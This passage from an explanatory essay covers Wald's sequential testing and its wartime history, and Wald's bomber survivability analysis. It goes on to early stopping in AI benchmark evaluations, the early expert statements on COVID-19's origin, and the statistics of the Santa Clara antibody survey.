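| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Because of the stricter thresholds, a test with five looks that runs to its full length needs about a fifth more observations than a fixed test with the same statistical power. But when there is a real difference, the test often stops early, so it needs fewer observations on average.

Wald's inspector checks the results after every fuze and still keeps the error rates near 5 percent, because the limits were calculated to allow for every possible stopping point. The inspector saves time by setting the stopping rule before the first result arrives. George Barnard, a British statistician who developed similar methods during the war, pointed out another advantage in a passage that Wojton and colleagues quote. Experimenters can use plausible guesses about the result to plan the work, and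 a wrong guess affects "only the amount of work we do", not whether the conclusion is valid. This is very useful in an emergency, when people have to guess a lot.

### Secrecy and parallel discoveries

One precursor of the idea was a 1929 proposal by Harold Dodge and Harry Romig to inspect a small sample first and take a second one only if the first was inconclusive. Wald supplied a general theory, which the group circulated in 1943 in a restricted report known as the "green book." The National Defense Research Committee, which oversaw the work, thought the method useful enough to keep from the enemy. Harold Freeman, who wrote the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008), was the only student in a course where Wald taught the report's contents while they were still classified. One of the mathematical results behind the test was not restricted, and Wald published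 it in 1944.

Wald (1945) published the full theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* in June 1945, two months before Japan surrendered. A US government catalogue lists a reprint of the paper as "No longer restricted". His book followed in 1947. By then, according to Casselman, thousands of wartime production facilities had used the method, apparently with great success. The savings from a single test are easy to calculate, as in the fuze example, but Casselman does not give a measured total for the factories.

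In Britain, Barnard led a group called SR17 at the Ministry of Supply. Armitage explains that Wald started from the error rates an inspector wanted and worked out a sampling scheme, whereas Barnard started from a scheme and worked out its error rates. Barnard noticed that this resembled the old problem of a gambler who plays until he is ruined or rich, so some seventeenth- and eighteenth-century answers still applied. In a column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Terry Speed writes that Alan Turing's codebreaking method, Banburismus, used a form of sequential analysis before Wald did, but that the details stayed secret for decades. At least three people in two allied countries worked out versions of the same idea within a few years. Secrecy may have kept it from Germany, but it probably also made some of this duplication harder to avoid.

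### From shells to patients

Sequential tests suit medicine for much the same reason they suited the Navy. They reduce unnecessary observations, which in medicine means fewer patients on the worse treatment. Armitage published a book on sequential medical trials in 1960. Like other statisticians at the time, he preferred designs with a firm upper limit on the number of patients, because Wald's original test could occasionally run for a very long time. Interim analyses, which are planned looks at a trial's results while it is still running, had become routine long before the RECOVERY trial used them in the pandemic.

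Tests that stop early help only if results arrive quickly. Armitage's example of an unsuitable case is a social or medical policy whose effects take five years to appear, because everyone would already be enrolled by the time the first results came in.

Wojton and colleagues, reviewing the field for the Institute for Defense Analyses, found that recent US defence testing underused the method, even though the military's own tests had inspired it. Test planners often fix the number of runs, the conditions and the budget early in a formal plan. Sometimes scoring one run also takes longer than starting the next, or the people involved disagree about whether a run succeeded. A better formula would not solve these organisational problems.

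### The aircraft that did not return

Wald is now more famous for a story about bombers. In the popular version, the Air Force plotted the bullet holes on aircraft returning from missions and planned to add armour where the holes were most common. Wald told them to armour the engines, where there were hardly any holes, because aircraft hit in the engines had not come back. The Air Force's plan was an example of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived to be counted.

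Casselman compared the legend with the evidence. Wald's eight memoranda on aircraft damage are highly technical and contain no advice on where to put armour. Five are about how to use data on surviving aircraft alone to estimate an aircraft's chance of surviving a given number of hits. Only one deals with the vulnerability of different parts.

Casselman gives an example of the main method. Of 400 aircraft sent out, 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Nobody can examine the 20 lost aircraft, but if enemy fire caused every loss, all 20 were hit at least once. Adding the 60 that returned with hits gives 80 aircraft hit in all.

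Wald then imagined that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, so that every aircraft came home. Let $q$ be the chance of surviving one hit, and assume for simplicity that earlier hits do not weaken the aircraft. Only a fraction $q^2$ of aircraft that would have taken two dummy hits survive two real ones. The 20 that returned with two hits therefore stand for $20/q^2$ aircraft. Doing the same for every number of hits has to account for all 80:

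$$\frac{32}{q}+\frac{20}{q^2}+\frac{4}{q^3}+\frac{2}{q^4}+\frac{2}{q^5}=80$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.85$, so each hit had about a 15 percent chance of bringing an aircraft down. The calculation also suggests that about 12 of the 20 missing aircraft fell to their first hit and 5 to their second. Wald then found limits for the answer when the chance of survival decreases with each hit.

A similar argument works for the parts of an aircraft. Suppose, as an invented example, that engines make up a fifth of the target area but have only a tenth of the holes on returning aircraft. If hits fall evenly, 200 of every 1,000 strike an engine. Aircraft survive about 850 of the 1,000, and about 85 of those are engine hits. Aircraft therefore survive about 43 percent of engine hits, compared with about 96 percent of hits elsewhere.

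The legend's central insight is therefore real, and some evidence supports the rest of the story. In a reply to comments on his memoir, Wallis wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning aircraft, and that Wald had devised methods for estimating which parts were really vulnerable. Casselman learned of this after writing his article and conceded in a postscript that he had been too indignant. But neither Wallis's reply nor the memoranda record that Wald gave the advice about engines or that anyone moved armour because of it. The memoranda were nearly lost, but Wallis found them in a box when he moved house, and a colleague published them as Wald (1980). The publisher, the Center for Naval Analyses, notes that analysts had used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

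### Sequential tests of AI models

Developers and governments test AI models on large sets of questions or tasks, called benchmarks, and often repeat each item because a model's answers vary. This is slow and expensive. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions, which takes a million calls to a single model. Slow testing also leaves less time before release to fix any problems found. Several papers in 2026 borrow directly from Wald and his successors to shorten testing.

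Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's limits to results from 206 models that handle both images and text. When two models' scores differed by more than 2 points out of 100, their method usually cut the testing by at least 60 percent. They also report an 80 percent reduction when estimating one model's score to within 2.5 points, but much of that comes from accepting a less precise estimate, since the full benchmark gives the score to within about 1.35 points. Comparing models less than 1.2 points apart typically required the whole benchmark, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the same limitation. Developers checking whether a new version is slightly safer than the last one will often be able to skip very little of the testing.

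Other researchers want to check the results at any time, without fixing the number of checks in advance. *CELEUS* (2026) uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that generalises Wald's likelihood ratio. The tester rejects a claim about a model once this measure reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5 percent error rate. If the claim is true, the chance of ever rejecting it is at most $\alpha$, however often the tester checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this approach to audits in which the auditor chooses what to ask next based on the answers so far. A good auditor follows up suspicious answers, and ordinary statistical tests do not allow for that.

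Pilditch instead uses a tool called optstop, which stops a test when the range of plausible scores is narrow enough. Across nine experiments of about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have eliminated between 57 and 97 percent of the trials. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The tool uses Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with a prior estimate. On the Bayesian view, the reason for stopping doesn't change what the data show, so checking the data repeatedly requires no correction. Statisticians have argued about this since Barnard reviewed Wald's book in 1947. A regulator who relies on hundreds of evaluations has good reason to care how often the method is wrong, and Wald's limits control that error rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, ranges that should have contained the true score 94 percent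 of the time contained it only about 80 percent of the time.

Early stopping also requires the questions to be in random order. If a benchmark starts with its easy questions, a test that stops early will overrate the model. Inspect, the software that optstop works with, does not shuffle questions by default.

Rare behaviour is harder to test for. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, a test that stops after 300 has about a 74 percent chance of never seeing it. When the estimated rate of success is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies its uncertainty by five, which makes the test run longer. Pilditch had to check this safeguard separately because no model in the main experiments scored low enough to trigger it. A tester who wants a 95 percent chance of catching a behaviour that common needs about 3,000 attempts without an instance before declaring the model clear, and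 no stopping rule can lower that number.

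## Early expert statements on the origin of COVID-19

Wald's inspector decided in advance how much evidence would be enough to stop testing. Virologists had no such rule in early 2020, when people began asking where the new coronavirus had come from. By mid-March, prominent scientists had dismissed a laboratory origin in two short, very influential publications, a statement in *The Lancet* and a paper in *Nature Medicine*. Both expressed too much certainty, but neither relied on faked data, unlike the papers in the Surgisphere affair that spring.

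### What scientists knew in early 2020

Most virologists expected a natural spillover, in which an infected animal passes a virus to a person. A laboratory accident could have involved a virus that scientists had engineered, one they had grown repeatedly in cells or animals until it adapted (a process called passage), or a wild bat virus that infected them after they collected it. Evidence against engineering does little to rule out an accident with an unmodified wild virus.

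The epidemic was growing fast. *No credible evidence supporting claims of the laboratory engineering of SARS-CoV-2* (Liu, Saif and colleagues, 2020) reported more than 40,000 infections and 1,000 deaths by 10 February. A month later, cases had roughly tripled.

Scientists already had the virus's genome. The virus's closest known relative, a bat virus called RaTG13, was about 96 percent identical. The two genomes, each about 30,000 letters long, differed at some 1,200 positions, far too many for RaTG13 to be the direct parent. Many early patients had links to the Huanan market in Wuhan, where traders sold live wild animals. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the same city, studied bat coronaviruses.

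Much of the evidence that could have established the virus's origin was already gone. According to Health Policy Watch's *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19*, Chinese authorities shut the market on 31 December 2019, removed its animals without testing them and disinfected the site. Three days later, they ordered laboratories to hand over or destroy early samples.

Kristian Andersen, a biologist at Scripps Research in California, was worried by features of the virus's genome that looked engineered. One was the furin cleavage site, a short insertion that helps the virus infect human cells. On 31 January, Andersen told Anthony Fauci, who directed the US infectious disease institute, about his concerns. Fauci urged him to write a scientific paper, according to the *Los Angeles Times* column *House Republicans give a crash course in how to concoct a conspiracy theory*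 (2023). The next day, Fauci and at least a dozen other scientists held a conference call. Fauci wrote of the call that "there was not total agreement", according to Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary'* (2026).

### The statement in The Lancet

On 18 February, 27 scientists published *Statement in support of the scientists, public health professionals, and medical professionals* (Calisher, Carroll and colleagues, 2020), a letter backing their Chinese colleagues. They praised China's rapid sharing of data and wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories" that the disease did not arise naturally. They added that scientists who had analysed the genome "overwhelmingly conclude" that the virus came from wildlife.

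A virus from wildlife can still reach people through a laboratory. Times Higher Education pointed out that the letter did not address whether researchers had collected a natural virus and let it escape. Yet its condemnation was so broad that readers could think it covered every kind of laboratory accident.

The signatories cited nine sources for the claim about wildlife. One was a US government web page and another was a draft of Andersen's paper, which had gone online two days earlier. The draft argued against a laboratory origin, so the campaign group U.S. Right to Know was too harsh when it complained, in *EcoHealth Alliance orchestrated key scientists' statement on "natural origin" of SARS-CoV-2*, that the letter had no references to refute one. But emails that the group obtained show that one signatory, the virologist Linda Saif, asked for a sentence or two of evidence to be added. The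 organiser replied that they "should probably stick to a broad statement". Saif made the scientific case separately, in her commentary with Liu.

That organiser was Peter Daszak, the president of EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had funded and worked with the Wuhan institute for years. On 6 February, Daszak emailed a draft to several colleagues (Daszak, 2020, *A Statement in support of the scientists, public health and medical professionals*). He wanted the final version to look like "simply a letter from leading scientists". Further emails published by U.S. Right to Know show that he considered leaving off his own name and those of two collaborators, Ralph Baric and Linfa Wang, so that the letter would have "some distance from us". Baric agreed, because otherwise "it looks self-serving, and we lose impact". Of the three, only Daszak signed the letter.

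Four other signatories were directors, executives or advisers of EcoHealth Alliance. All 27 declared no competing interests.

*The Lancet* invited the signatories to reconsider their declarations, then published an addendum in June 2021 with a long disclosure about EcoHealth's work in China, including the creation of a small number of recombinant bat coronaviruses. Times Higher Education noted that the disclosure still did not name the Wuhan institute. Daszak withdrew from the journal's inquiry into the virus's origin, which he had been chairing.

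The next month, 24 of the 27 published a second letter, *Science, not speculation, is essential to determine how SARS-CoV-2 reached humans* (Calisher, Carroll and colleagues, 2021). Its disclosures are much fuller than the first letter's. One signatory had received US funding for a virus-hunting project that included the Wuhan institute, and another had sat on an advisory committee for one of the institute's centres.

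Readers therefore could not judge how independent the 27 opinions were. That does not make the conclusion wrong, since the people who work with bat viruses are also the people who know most about them. In fairness, the signatories were responding to real abuse. A spokesman for Daszak, quoted by The Western Journal, said Chinese scientists were receiving death threats at the time. The signatories also had reason to fear that accusations would make China less willing to share data.

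### The proximal origin paper

*The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, by Andersen, Rambaut and three colleagues (2020), said that its analyses "clearly show that SARS-CoV-2 is not a laboratory construct" and gave several scientific reasons.

The virus binds strongly to ACE2, a protein on human cells, but computer models had predicted that different amino acids at the binding site would work better. "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" argued that a designer would have used the predicted optimum, so natural selection was a better explanation. Smuggled pangolins also carried coronaviruses that matched the new virus at all six of the positions most important for binding, which showed that this feature could arise naturally.

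Engineers also usually start from a viral "backbone", a virus that they already know how to modify. "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" stated that the genome "irrefutably" did not come from any previously used backbone. This is good evidence against engineering from published materials, but much weaker evidence against engineering from a virus that a laboratory had not yet described. Outsiders could not check for such a virus, because the Wuhan institute's database of 22,000 wildlife samples had gone offline the previous autumn.

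"The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" also considered whether the virus had emerged through passage, the repeated growth of a virus in cell culture or animals. Scientists had seen new polybasic cleavage sites arise only after prolonged passage of bird flu viruses, and passage would have required a very similar starting virus, which nobody had reported. The paper also predicted that sugar molecules would sit beside the cleavage site, which suggested that the virus had evolved in a host with an immune system rather than in cell culture.

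"The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" was less careful in its ending. It said it was "currently impossible to prove or disprove the other theories" of the virus's origin, but its next sentence said "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Both statements can be true, but the paper gave a weak reason for the second. It said that all of the virus's notable features, including the cleavage site, had been observed in related coronaviruses in nature. Earlier, it had reported that none of the bat or pangolin relatives sampled so far had such a site. The natural examples came from more distant coronaviruses, such as one that causes colds.

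Andersen and his colleagues said that more data could change the balance of evidence, and suggested looking for an intermediate host and sequencing very early cases. But they mostly dropped these caveats when they addressed the public. Lab Manager's *COVID-19 Epidemic Has a Natural Origin, Scientists Say* quotes Andersen saying "we can firmly determine" that the virus arose through natural processes. A Johns Hopkins review of the paper used the more cautious word "likely".

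### What the authors told one another

Congressional investigators and journalists later obtained many of the authors' private messages. The authors' opponents selected most of the extracts that became famous, so these should be read with some care, but several are hard to reconcile with the certainty the authors expressed in print.

On 1 February 2020, Edward Holmes, one of the five, wrote that the virus's features were "exactly what was expected by engineering", according to Public's *Top Scientists Misled Congress About Covid Origins*. Andersen called natural selection and accidental release "both plausible scenarios explaining the data" in another message, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. In April, nearly a month after the paper was published, he was "still not fully convinced that no culture was involved", according to a message quoted by Conservative Daily News. "Culture"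 here means growing the virus in a laboratory. That month, Fauci cited the paper from the White House podium as evidence of a natural origin.

Fauci's diary, which came out in July 2026, covers the conference call of 1 February. Rand Paul's Senate office reports in *Featured Files* (2026) that about half the scientists on the call believed that the virus looked "constructed". Paul, a Republican senator, is a leading critic of Fauci and the authors. The call took place about six weeks before the paper appeared, so the diary shows the scientists' early uncertainty, not what the authors believed when they published.

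The authors say that they changed their minds as evidence came in. *Scientists grilled on covid lab-leak theory in House* (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette) reports this defence and quotes Andersen's testimony that the accusations against them were "absurd and false". The timing partly supports them. They cited a preprint for the pangolin sequences that was dated 7 February, six days after the call with Fauci. The news outlet *Public* reports that they renamed their message channel from "Project-Wuhan_Engineering" to "Project-Wuhan_Pangolin", as one would expect if the pangolin data had changed their minds.

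Critics also cite an email in which Andersen described the group's main work as "trying to disprove any type of lab theory". The House Oversight Committee published it as evidence of a predetermined conclusion. It's weak evidence, because trying to disprove a hypothesis is a normal way to test it. The group's explanation is convincing for the claim about engineering, but less so for the claim about every laboratory scenario, because Andersen still had doubts about ruling out cell culture after the paper appeared.

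Holmes's doubts also returned. In a September 2021 message that Pielke quotes in *We Just Need to Re-Convince Ourselves It's Coincidence*, he found it "very striking" that a virus with a furin cleavage site had appeared in a city named on a grant proposal to work on such sites. The proposal was new evidence that he and his co-authors could not have used in 2020.

### From fringe theory to open question

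Journalists began dismissing a laboratory origin before *The Lancet* published anything. On 17 February, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* accused Senator Tom Cotton of repeating a "fringe theory". According to *Tablet*, Cotton had said on television that there was no evidence that the disease came from the laboratory, but that someone should ask whether it did.

The expert statements then made the dismissal of a laboratory origin look authoritative. Times Higher Education counted more than 350 mentions of the *Lancet* letter in news stories. Poynter (2021) describes fact-checkers who gave laboratory claims their worst rating, although nobody had identified the source of the virus. Facebook banned such claims as misinformation until 2021.

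It is harder to tell how much the statements silenced scientists. Birrell reports hearing from many frustrated experts, some of whom could not get even letters published. Journals reject most of what they receive, so these accounts don't prove suppression. But a scientist who read that leading colleagues had condemned "conspiracy theories" had an obvious reason to keep quiet.

Politics made this worse. The writer Jonathan Chait argued, according to Columbia Journalism Review, that Donald Trump and his allies had conflated the idea of an accidental leak with the wild claim that China had released a bioweapon, and that journalists then rejected both with the same confidence.

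In the spring of 2021, 18 scientists called in the journal *Science* for a proper investigation of both natural spillover from animals and accidental release from a laboratory. In June, the Japanese government asked for a second, independent study in China (Permanent Mission of Japan in Geneva, *Investigation into the origins of COVID-19*, 2021). The World Health Organization (WHO) proposed a study that would include audits of Wuhan laboratories, but China rejected it.

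In *How news media and politics drive the lab leak theory*, Lo argued that the politics had changed and the science had not. If so, the mood went beyond the evidence before the politics changed, afterwards, or both. In the summer of 2021, Susan Weiss, who had co-written the February 2020 commentary with Liu and Saif, helped to write a more measured assessment, *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy* (Casadevall, Weiss and Imperiale, 2021). She and her co-authors still favoured an animal source, but warned that science could provide "only probabilities, not certainty".

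### The evidence since 2021

The evidence for natural spillover became considerably stronger in 2022. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who had signed the letter in *Science*, led a study that mapped the earliest known cases and found that they clustered around the Huanan market, including cases with no known link to it. A related study, *SARS-CoV-2 emergence very likely resulted from at least two zoonotic events* (Pekar, Magee and colleagues), identified two early lineages of the virus and inferred that it had jumped to people at least twice. Two separate jumps are easy to explain if infected animals were on sale, but would require two accidents if the virus came from a laboratory. Four of the proximal origin authors were also co-authors of this second study.

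In 2024, a team that again included Worobey reported genetic material from raccoon dogs, civets and other susceptible animals in the same corner of the market as samples that tested positive for the virus. This indicates that the animals were present where the virus was found, but it does not prove that any of them was infected.

Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports Worobey's estimate that the odds of the clustering being a coincidence were 1 in 10,000. This is not the probability that the virus came from a laboratory, and it depends heavily on the early case data. Suppose there was a 2 percent chance that doctors had looked for cases so selectively that they would have found this pattern whatever the origin. The chance of seeing the pattern after a laboratory leak would then be about 2 percent, or 200 times Worobey's figure. If a market spillover would almost certainly have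 produced the pattern, the evidence would favour a spillover by about 50 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1. That is still strong evidence, and the clustering of cases without market links counts against such selective searching.

The best argument for a laboratory origin starts with a 2018 grant proposal called DEFUSE. EcoHealth Alliance, the Wuhan institute and researchers at the University of North Carolina asked the Pentagon's research agency for money to insert furin cleavage sites into SARS-like coronaviruses. The agency rejected the proposal, and there is no evidence that anyone did the work. But a virus with such a site then appeared in the city where one of the partners was based, and nobody has found the site in any close relative. Andersen and colleagues had predicted in 2020 that relatives with the site would probably turn up. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist who has argued much of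 this case, also notes that investigators of SARS and MERS quickly found key evidence that is still missing for COVID-19. She accepts that several natural scenarios remain plausible.

Nobody has produced evidence that the Wuhan institute had a close ancestor of the virus. A different team found the closest relative now known in bats in Laos.

### Official assessments up to late 2026

American intelligence agencies have never agreed on the origin of COVID-19. The CIA, with low confidence, and the FBI, with moderate confidence, consider a research-related origin more likely, while other assessments have favoured natural transmission. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* describes an assessment from as early as May 2020 by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, that gave the two theories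 equal weight.

In June 2025, a WHO advisory group of 27 experts reported that "the weight of available evidence" suggested a natural spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. But China had not supplied much of the information needed to assess a laboratory leak. The group said the origin would remain "inconclusive" until China supplied that information or other data appeared.

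The White House had already published a page titled *Lab Leak* (The White House, 2025), which presents a laboratory origin as fact. That claim is at least as overconfident as anything the virologists wrote in 2020, and the scientific evidence for it is weaker. In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the departing director of national intelligence, released nearly 400 pages of files and accused Fauci of funding the research that "sparked COVID". *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* (DiResta, 2026) finds no proof of this in the files. They did contain analysts' debates about the evidence and a decision not to use Fauci as a reviewer because he would appear to have a conflict of interest.

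Fauci declined to answer questions more than 100 times at a Senate hearing in July, and the committee later voted along party lines to refer him for prosecution. The dispute over records continues. In November, a retired CIA officer challenged the intelligence office's claim that it could not release more records (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*). The hearing, the referral and the records dispute have not produced an infected market animal or a matching virus from a laboratory.

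### A consensus can be right and still premature

A natural origin is probably the better-supported explanation today, but that does not justify the scientists' confidence in 2020. Most of the best evidence for a market origin came two years later.

Suppose that the evidence in March 2020 justified 80 percent confidence in a natural origin, but experts spoke as if they were 99 percent sure. In 100 similar cases they would be wrong about 20 times, when 99 percent confidence implies about one error. They would still probably be right in any one case. Finding that they were right would therefore be only weak evidence that the higher confidence was justified, favouring 99 percent over 80 percent by a ratio of 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24 to 1.

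These statements are better judged by what the scientists knew when they wrote them. "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" had good grounds for doubting deliberate engineering, but much weaker grounds for dismissing an accident with a natural or cultured virus. Its authors' messages, along with the Livermore assessment two months later, suggest that informed people still took such an accident seriously. The *Lancet* signatories went further by condemning a view they had not shown to be false.

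Proof of a natural origin would not settle whether the statements discouraged inquiry. They probably made little difference to the evidence in Wuhan, because Chinese officials had cleared the market and restricted samples before either statement appeared. They probably did more to narrow the debate elsewhere, at least until 2021, though how much is uncertain because Trump's involvement would have made a laboratory origin an awkward subject for many scientists anyway.

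There was also little need to settle the question so soon. Doctors could treat patients without knowing the origin of the virus, and governments could have tightened rules on both the wildlife trade and laboratory safety in the meantime. The urgent problem the signatories described was that rumours were harming Chinese scientists and the sharing of data. They could have condemned the threats and the bioweapon stories, and said that a natural origin looked likely, without taking a position on whether there had been an accident.

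## The Santa Clara antibody survey and the flood of preprints

The early statements on the virus's origin came out in leading medical journals, but much of the other research of 2020 reached the public as preprints. The preprint shared most on Twitter was a Stanford survey that put infections in Santa Clara County, California, at 50 to 85 times the official count. The official count did miss most infections, but the researchers claimed far more precision than their data allowed.

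### The flood of preprints

Scientists had made little use of preprints in earlier epidemics. Fewer than 5 percent of journal articles on the Ebola and Zika outbreaks of the 2010s had preprints, though those preprints came out about 100 days before the articles, according to The Economist's *Scientific research on the coronavirus is being released in a torrent*.

In *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (2021), Fraser, Brierley and colleagues counted more than 125,000 publications on COVID-19 that had appeared by the end of October 2020. (Such counts vary widely, and Mello and Magnus's was much lower.) About a quarter were preprints, down from 35 percent at the end of April. The two main servers for biology and medicine, bioRxiv and medRxiv, posted 10,232 of them. bioRxiv had posted 78 preprints on Zika and 10 on Ebola during the whole of those earlier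 epidemics.

Journalists also used preprints much more than before. About 29 percent of the COVID-19 preprints on the two servers appeared in at least one news story, compared with 1 percent of preprints on other subjects. Of the scientists who posted COVID-19 preprints, 85 percent had never posted on either server before.

Both servers screen submissions for plagiarism and basic scientific content, and medRxiv also asks about ethics approval, trial registration and conflicts of interest, according to Editage's *The role of preprints in aiding the speedy dissemination of COVID-19 research*. Caixin's *Preprint Platforms Tighten Rules to Deter Bad Coronavirus Research* (2020) reported that they became stricter that spring after some papers drew outlandish conclusions. One such paper, from late January, claimed that similarities between the new virus and HIV were "unlikely to be fortuitous"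 (Undark's *In the Race to Crack Covid-19, Scientists Bypass Peer Review* (2020)). Its authors withdrew it within three days, after intense criticism, but it became the fourth most tweeted COVID-19 preprint of the period. Screening can catch a missing ethics approval or an absurd claim, but it is a poor way to find statistical mistakes in a plausible paper.

### How preprints compared with published versions

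Several teams have compared preprints with the journal articles that followed. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) examined 184 pairs from the first months of the pandemic. A main conclusion changed materially in 17 percent of the COVID-19 abstracts and 7 percent of those on other subjects, but only one abstract in the sample reversed its conclusion.

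In later and more clinical samples, preprints matched their journal versions more closely. Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*, found the same interpretation in 96 percent of 547 pairs of preprints and journal articles. Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, found that no conclusions changed in 109 randomised trials of COVID-19 drugs. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* found that 55 percent of 119 trials differed somewhere between versions, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

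The main dissenting study is *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020). According to Davidson and colleagues, it found significant changes in the results or the abstract's conclusions in 55 percent of 66 pairs. The studies it examined came from the first months of the pandemic, when teams were working fastest.

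These comparisons leave out preprints that no journal published, which is somewhat like studying only the bombers that came back. In Janda and colleagues' sample, 23 percent of the preprints were still unpublished two years later. Agreement between two versions also doesn't show that either is right. The Santa Clara preprint's middle estimate was that 2.75 percent of the county had been infected, and the journal version gave 2.8 percent, but the range of uncertainty around that figure roughly doubled. The paper would still count as a success in a comparison of headline figures.

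### The survey

In early April 2020, nobody knew how many Americans had caught the virus. Tests for the virus itself were scarce and mostly went to people who were very ill. Antibodies, which the immune system makes in response to an infection, stay in the blood after the virus has gone, so an antibody survey can find infections that doctors missed. If doctors had missed many infections, the disease was much less deadly than the ratio of deaths to confirmed cases suggested.

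*COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) reported tests of 3,330 people at three drive-through sites on 3 and 4 April. The team included John Ioannidis, who was famous for arguing that most published research findings are false, and the health economist Jay Bhattacharya. Fifty people, or 1.5 percent, tested positive. The team estimated that 48,000 to 81,000 people in the county had been infected, compared with 956 confirmed cases, and that the virus killed only 0.12 to 0.2 percent of the people it infected.

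The team recruited volunteers through Facebook advertisements and registered 3,285 adults in about a day, each of whom could bring a child. This let people select themselves, and anyone who had been ill and could not get a test had a good reason to sign up. Bhattacharya's wife also emailed parents at a high school in Los Altos, a wealthy town, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford study finds COVID-19 cases were undercounted 50- to 85-fold* (2020). Bhattacharya said the researchers had not authorised the email and that they slowed recruitment from wealthy areas when they noticed its effect.

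The volunteers were not representative of the county. Sixty-three percent were women and only 8 percent were Hispanic, compared with 26 percent of residents. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each combination of sex, ethnicity and postal code to match its share of the county's population. If a group's share of the county was three times its share of the sample, each person in that group counted three times. The weighting raised the positive rate from 1.5 to 2.8 percent.

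Much of this increase depends on very few people. Of 266 Hispanic volunteers, 13 tested positive (4.9 percent), compared with 21 of 2,118 white volunteers (1.0 percent). Weighting by ethnicity alone raises the overall rate to about 2.3 percent, and those 13 people then account for more than half of it. Weighting can correct for the number of Hispanic volunteers, but it can't correct the estimate if those who came were more likely to have been ill than their neighbours.

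### The false positives

An antibody test's sensitivity is the share of infected people it detects, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people it correctly calls negative. If a proportion $\pi$ of people have been infected, the proportion who test positive is

$$r = \pi \, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

where $Se$ is the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The first term counts true positives and the second counts false ones. Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction

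$$\pi = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper.

The preprint's range comes from putting different test data into this formula. The kit's manufacturer reported a sensitivity of 91.8 percent and a specificity of 99.5 percent, which changes the weighted rate from 2.81 to 2.5 percent. At Stanford, the kit detected only 25 of 37 known cases but gave no false positives in 30 samples. At that rate, the survey would have missed about a third of infections, and the estimate rises to 2.81/0.676 = 4.2 percent. The range of "50 to 85 times" therefore came from two best guesses and did not include the uncertainty around each.

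When few people have been infected, a test's specificity matters most, because nearly everyone tested is uninfected and could produce a false positive. The researchers had 401 blood samples known to be negative, 371 from the manufacturer and 30 from Stanford. Two tested positive, a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. At that rate, 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 17 false positives.

But two errors are too few to measure a rate precisely. The upper end of the 95 percent interval is a false-positive rate of about 1.8 percent, the rate at which two or fewer errors in 401 samples would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. That rate would produce 60 false positives in 3,330 uninfected people, more than the 50 positives in the survey. At 1.5 percent, which is enough to produce all 50, two or fewer errors in 401 would happen about 6 percent of the time. So the test data could not rule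 out that all 50 were false.

The table shows how the estimate changes with specificity, taking sensitivity as 80 percent.

| Specificity | False positives if nobody was infected | Corrected rate, unweighted | Infections per confirmed case, unweighted | Corrected rate, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 50 | 0% | 0 | 1.7% |
| 99.0% | 33 | 0.6% | 13 | 2.3% |
| 99.5% | 17 | 1.3% | 26 | 2.9% |
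| 100% | 0 | 1.9% | 38 | 3.5% |

Without weighting, lowering the test's specificity from 99.5 to 98.5 percent reduces the estimate from 24,000 infections to none. Even with perfect specificity, the unweighted results stay below 50 infections per confirmed case, so the headline estimate also depended on the weighting. The weighted rate stays above zero at 98.5 percent only because the positives tended to come from groups with large weights. If all the positives were false, their concentration in those groups was chance, and the weighting magnified its effect.

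### The critics

The preprint went online on 17 April. Two days later Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, published *Concerns with that Stanford study of coronavirus prevalence* (2020) on his blog. A reader who had noticed the false-positive problem prompted the post. Gelman wrote that the authors "owe us all an apology", and Salon used the phrase in the headline of *Scientists feud over hyped Stanford coronavirus antibody study* (2020). He told The Stanford Daily that the true rate was obviously above zero, "but the data are consistent with zero".

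Many people took this criticism to be broader than it was. When a Stanford medical professor later said that Gelman had recanted, Gelman replied in *Stanford medical school professor misrepresents what I wrote* (2024) that he had not. His objection had always been that the study gave no strong evidence for its numbers, not that the numbers were wrong.

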